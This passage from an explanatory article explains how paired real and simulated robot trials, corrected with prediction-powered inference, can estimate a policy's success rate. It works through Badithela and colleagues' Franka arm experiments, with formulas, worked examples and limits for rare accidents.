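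Something similar happened with a real Franka arm in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025), which used a physics simulator, ManiSkill3, instead of generated video. The arm had to put various objects into a box, and each attempt received a score between 0 and 1 for how far it got. In one set of starting positions, the average score was 0.98 on the real robot and 0.93 in simulation. But the correlation between paired scores was −0.05, so the simulated scores were practically no help in predicting which real attempts would go badly.

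Badithela and colleagues call it extremely challenging to predict the outcome from one particular starting position. This is partly because a real robot can succeed and then fail from what looks like the same start, when the lighting or the object's position has changed slightly. Some policies also choose their movements partly at random. A command check avoids this randomness because the movements are already fixed when it runs, but small differences in the scene can still change the outcome.

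### Correcting a success rate with paired runs

A simulator that is wrong about individual runs can still help estimate a policy's overall success rate if engineers measure the simulator's average error. Badithela and colleagues do this with *prediction-powered inference*, a statistical method that combines many easily made predictions with a few reliable measurements.

As an invented example, suppose a policy succeeds in 80 per cent of 1,000 simulated runs. The engineers run another 50 cases both in simulation and on the robot, and it succeeds in 78 per cent of them in simulation and 62 per cent in reality. In these pairs, the simulator is 16 points too optimistic. Subtracting 16 from 80 gives a corrected estimate of 64 per cent. In general, with N extra simulated runs and n pairs, the estimate is

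$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-f_i)$$

where f is a simulated result and y a real one, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. The second term is the correction. It removes the simulator's bias on average, whatever causes the bias, provided that both sets of cases are random samples from the same range of situations.

How precise the estimate is depends on how closely the paired results are related:

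$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{\sigma_f^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_y^2+\sigma_f^2-2\rho\,\sigma_y\sigma_f}{n}$$

Here σ² is the variance of the simulated or real results, and ρ is the correlation between them within the pairs. More simulated runs shrink only the first term. Using the 50 real trials alone would give a variance of σ_y²/n. Even with unlimited simulation, the combined estimate is therefore better only if

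$$\rho > \frac{\sigma_f}{2\sigma_y}$$

In the example, ρ has to exceed about 0.43. The 50 pairs could have reached the same percentages in different ways:

| | Closely related results | Unrelated results |
|---|---|---|
| Success in simulation only | 9 pairs | 15 pairs |
| Success in reality only | 1 pair | 7 pairs |
| Correlation | 0.58 | −0.02 |
| Corrected estimate, with approximate 95% interval | 64% ± 12 points | 64% ± 18 points |

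The 50 real trials alone would give an estimate of 62 per cent, plus or minus 13 points. The combined estimate is as precise as one from about 65 real trials if the simulated and real results are closely related, but if they are unrelated, the engineers would have done better to ignore the simulator.

Even the closely related results would make a poor command check. The robot failed in 19 of the 50 pairs, and the simulator showed success in 9 of those 19.

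### Savings in real trials

Badithela and colleagues measured how many real trials the method saves. They used two policies and about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and calculated each estimate from 60 paired results. One policy had learned to pick up a tomato and put it on a plate, and the team tested whether it could handle other objects. The other was π0, a general-purpose robot model that they had trained further on seven objects.

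| Test | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of real minus simulated scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π0, three starting positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

In the last test, subtracting the simulated scores doubled the variance, so running more simulations could not help. Most of the change came from leaving out the hardest starting position, because nearly every remaining attempt succeeded and there was little variation for the simulator to predict. The method may therefore help little when a robot is already very reliable.

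The variances alone would suggest savings of nearly half for the tomato policy. The measured savings are smaller partly because Badithela and colleagues use intervals that remain valid for small samples and any distribution of scores. A related method, control variates, weights the simulated results by how well they match the real ones, so a poor simulator does less harm. But in the team's tests, the intervals from control variates could become less reliable as simulated runs were added.

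The researchers also improved the correlations by matching the random numbers the policy used in simulation and reality, and by averaging 20 simulated runs from slightly different positions for each real start. Averaging suits an estimate of overall performance, but a command check would still have to turn a result such as 14 successes in 20 into a decision to allow or block the command.

The experiment did not fully meet the method's sampling condition. No large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists, so the extra simulations used objects from another library. In the test with four starting positions, π0's average simulated score was 0.82 on the paired objects and 0.77 on the extra ones. The correction cannot remove this difference, because it measures the simulator's error only on the paired objects. The corrected estimate is therefore about 0.78, although the real average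 was 0.825. If the extra objects were harder to handle, the estimate applies to a different mix of objects from the one used in the real trials.

Engineers also have to repeat the paired runs when they change the policy or the task. The simulator underestimated the tomato policy's average score by about 0.06 and π0's by less than 0.01, so applying the tomato policy's correction to π0 would have made π0's estimate worse. Chen and Weng's 2026 certificates have the same limitation.

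### Accidents that 50 pairs may not contain

A success rate of 64 per cent leaves plenty of failures to learn from, but serious accidents are much rarer. If one run in 1,000 injures somebody, there is a 95 per cent chance that 50 real runs will include no injury. Even if one run in 100 does, the chance is 61 per cent.

Suppose the 1,000 extra simulated runs include one accident, and the 50 pairs include none, either in simulation or in reality. The measured correction is then zero, and the corrected estimate is 0.1 per cent, the same as the simulator's prediction. Because all 50 differences are zero, the ordinary variance formula adds no uncertainty for the correction and gives an interval of about 0.2 percentage points on either side. Yet 50 real runs without an accident rule out only accident rates above about 5.8 per cent, by the sampling bound used for the wheeled robots. The small-sample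 intervals of Badithela and colleagues avoid this false precision, but they would be too wide to support a claim of one accident in 1,000 runs.

Estimating what share of accident-causing commands a check would approve is harder still, because the estimate can only use runs that end in a real accident. If one run in 1,000 does, collecting 50 accidents would take about 50,000 real runs. Engineers can instead stage dangerous scenes with props, as the DeepMind team did with the scissors, and record how often the generated video shows the harm. Fifty such scenes would give a usable detection rate, but only for the hazards that the engineers had thought to stage.
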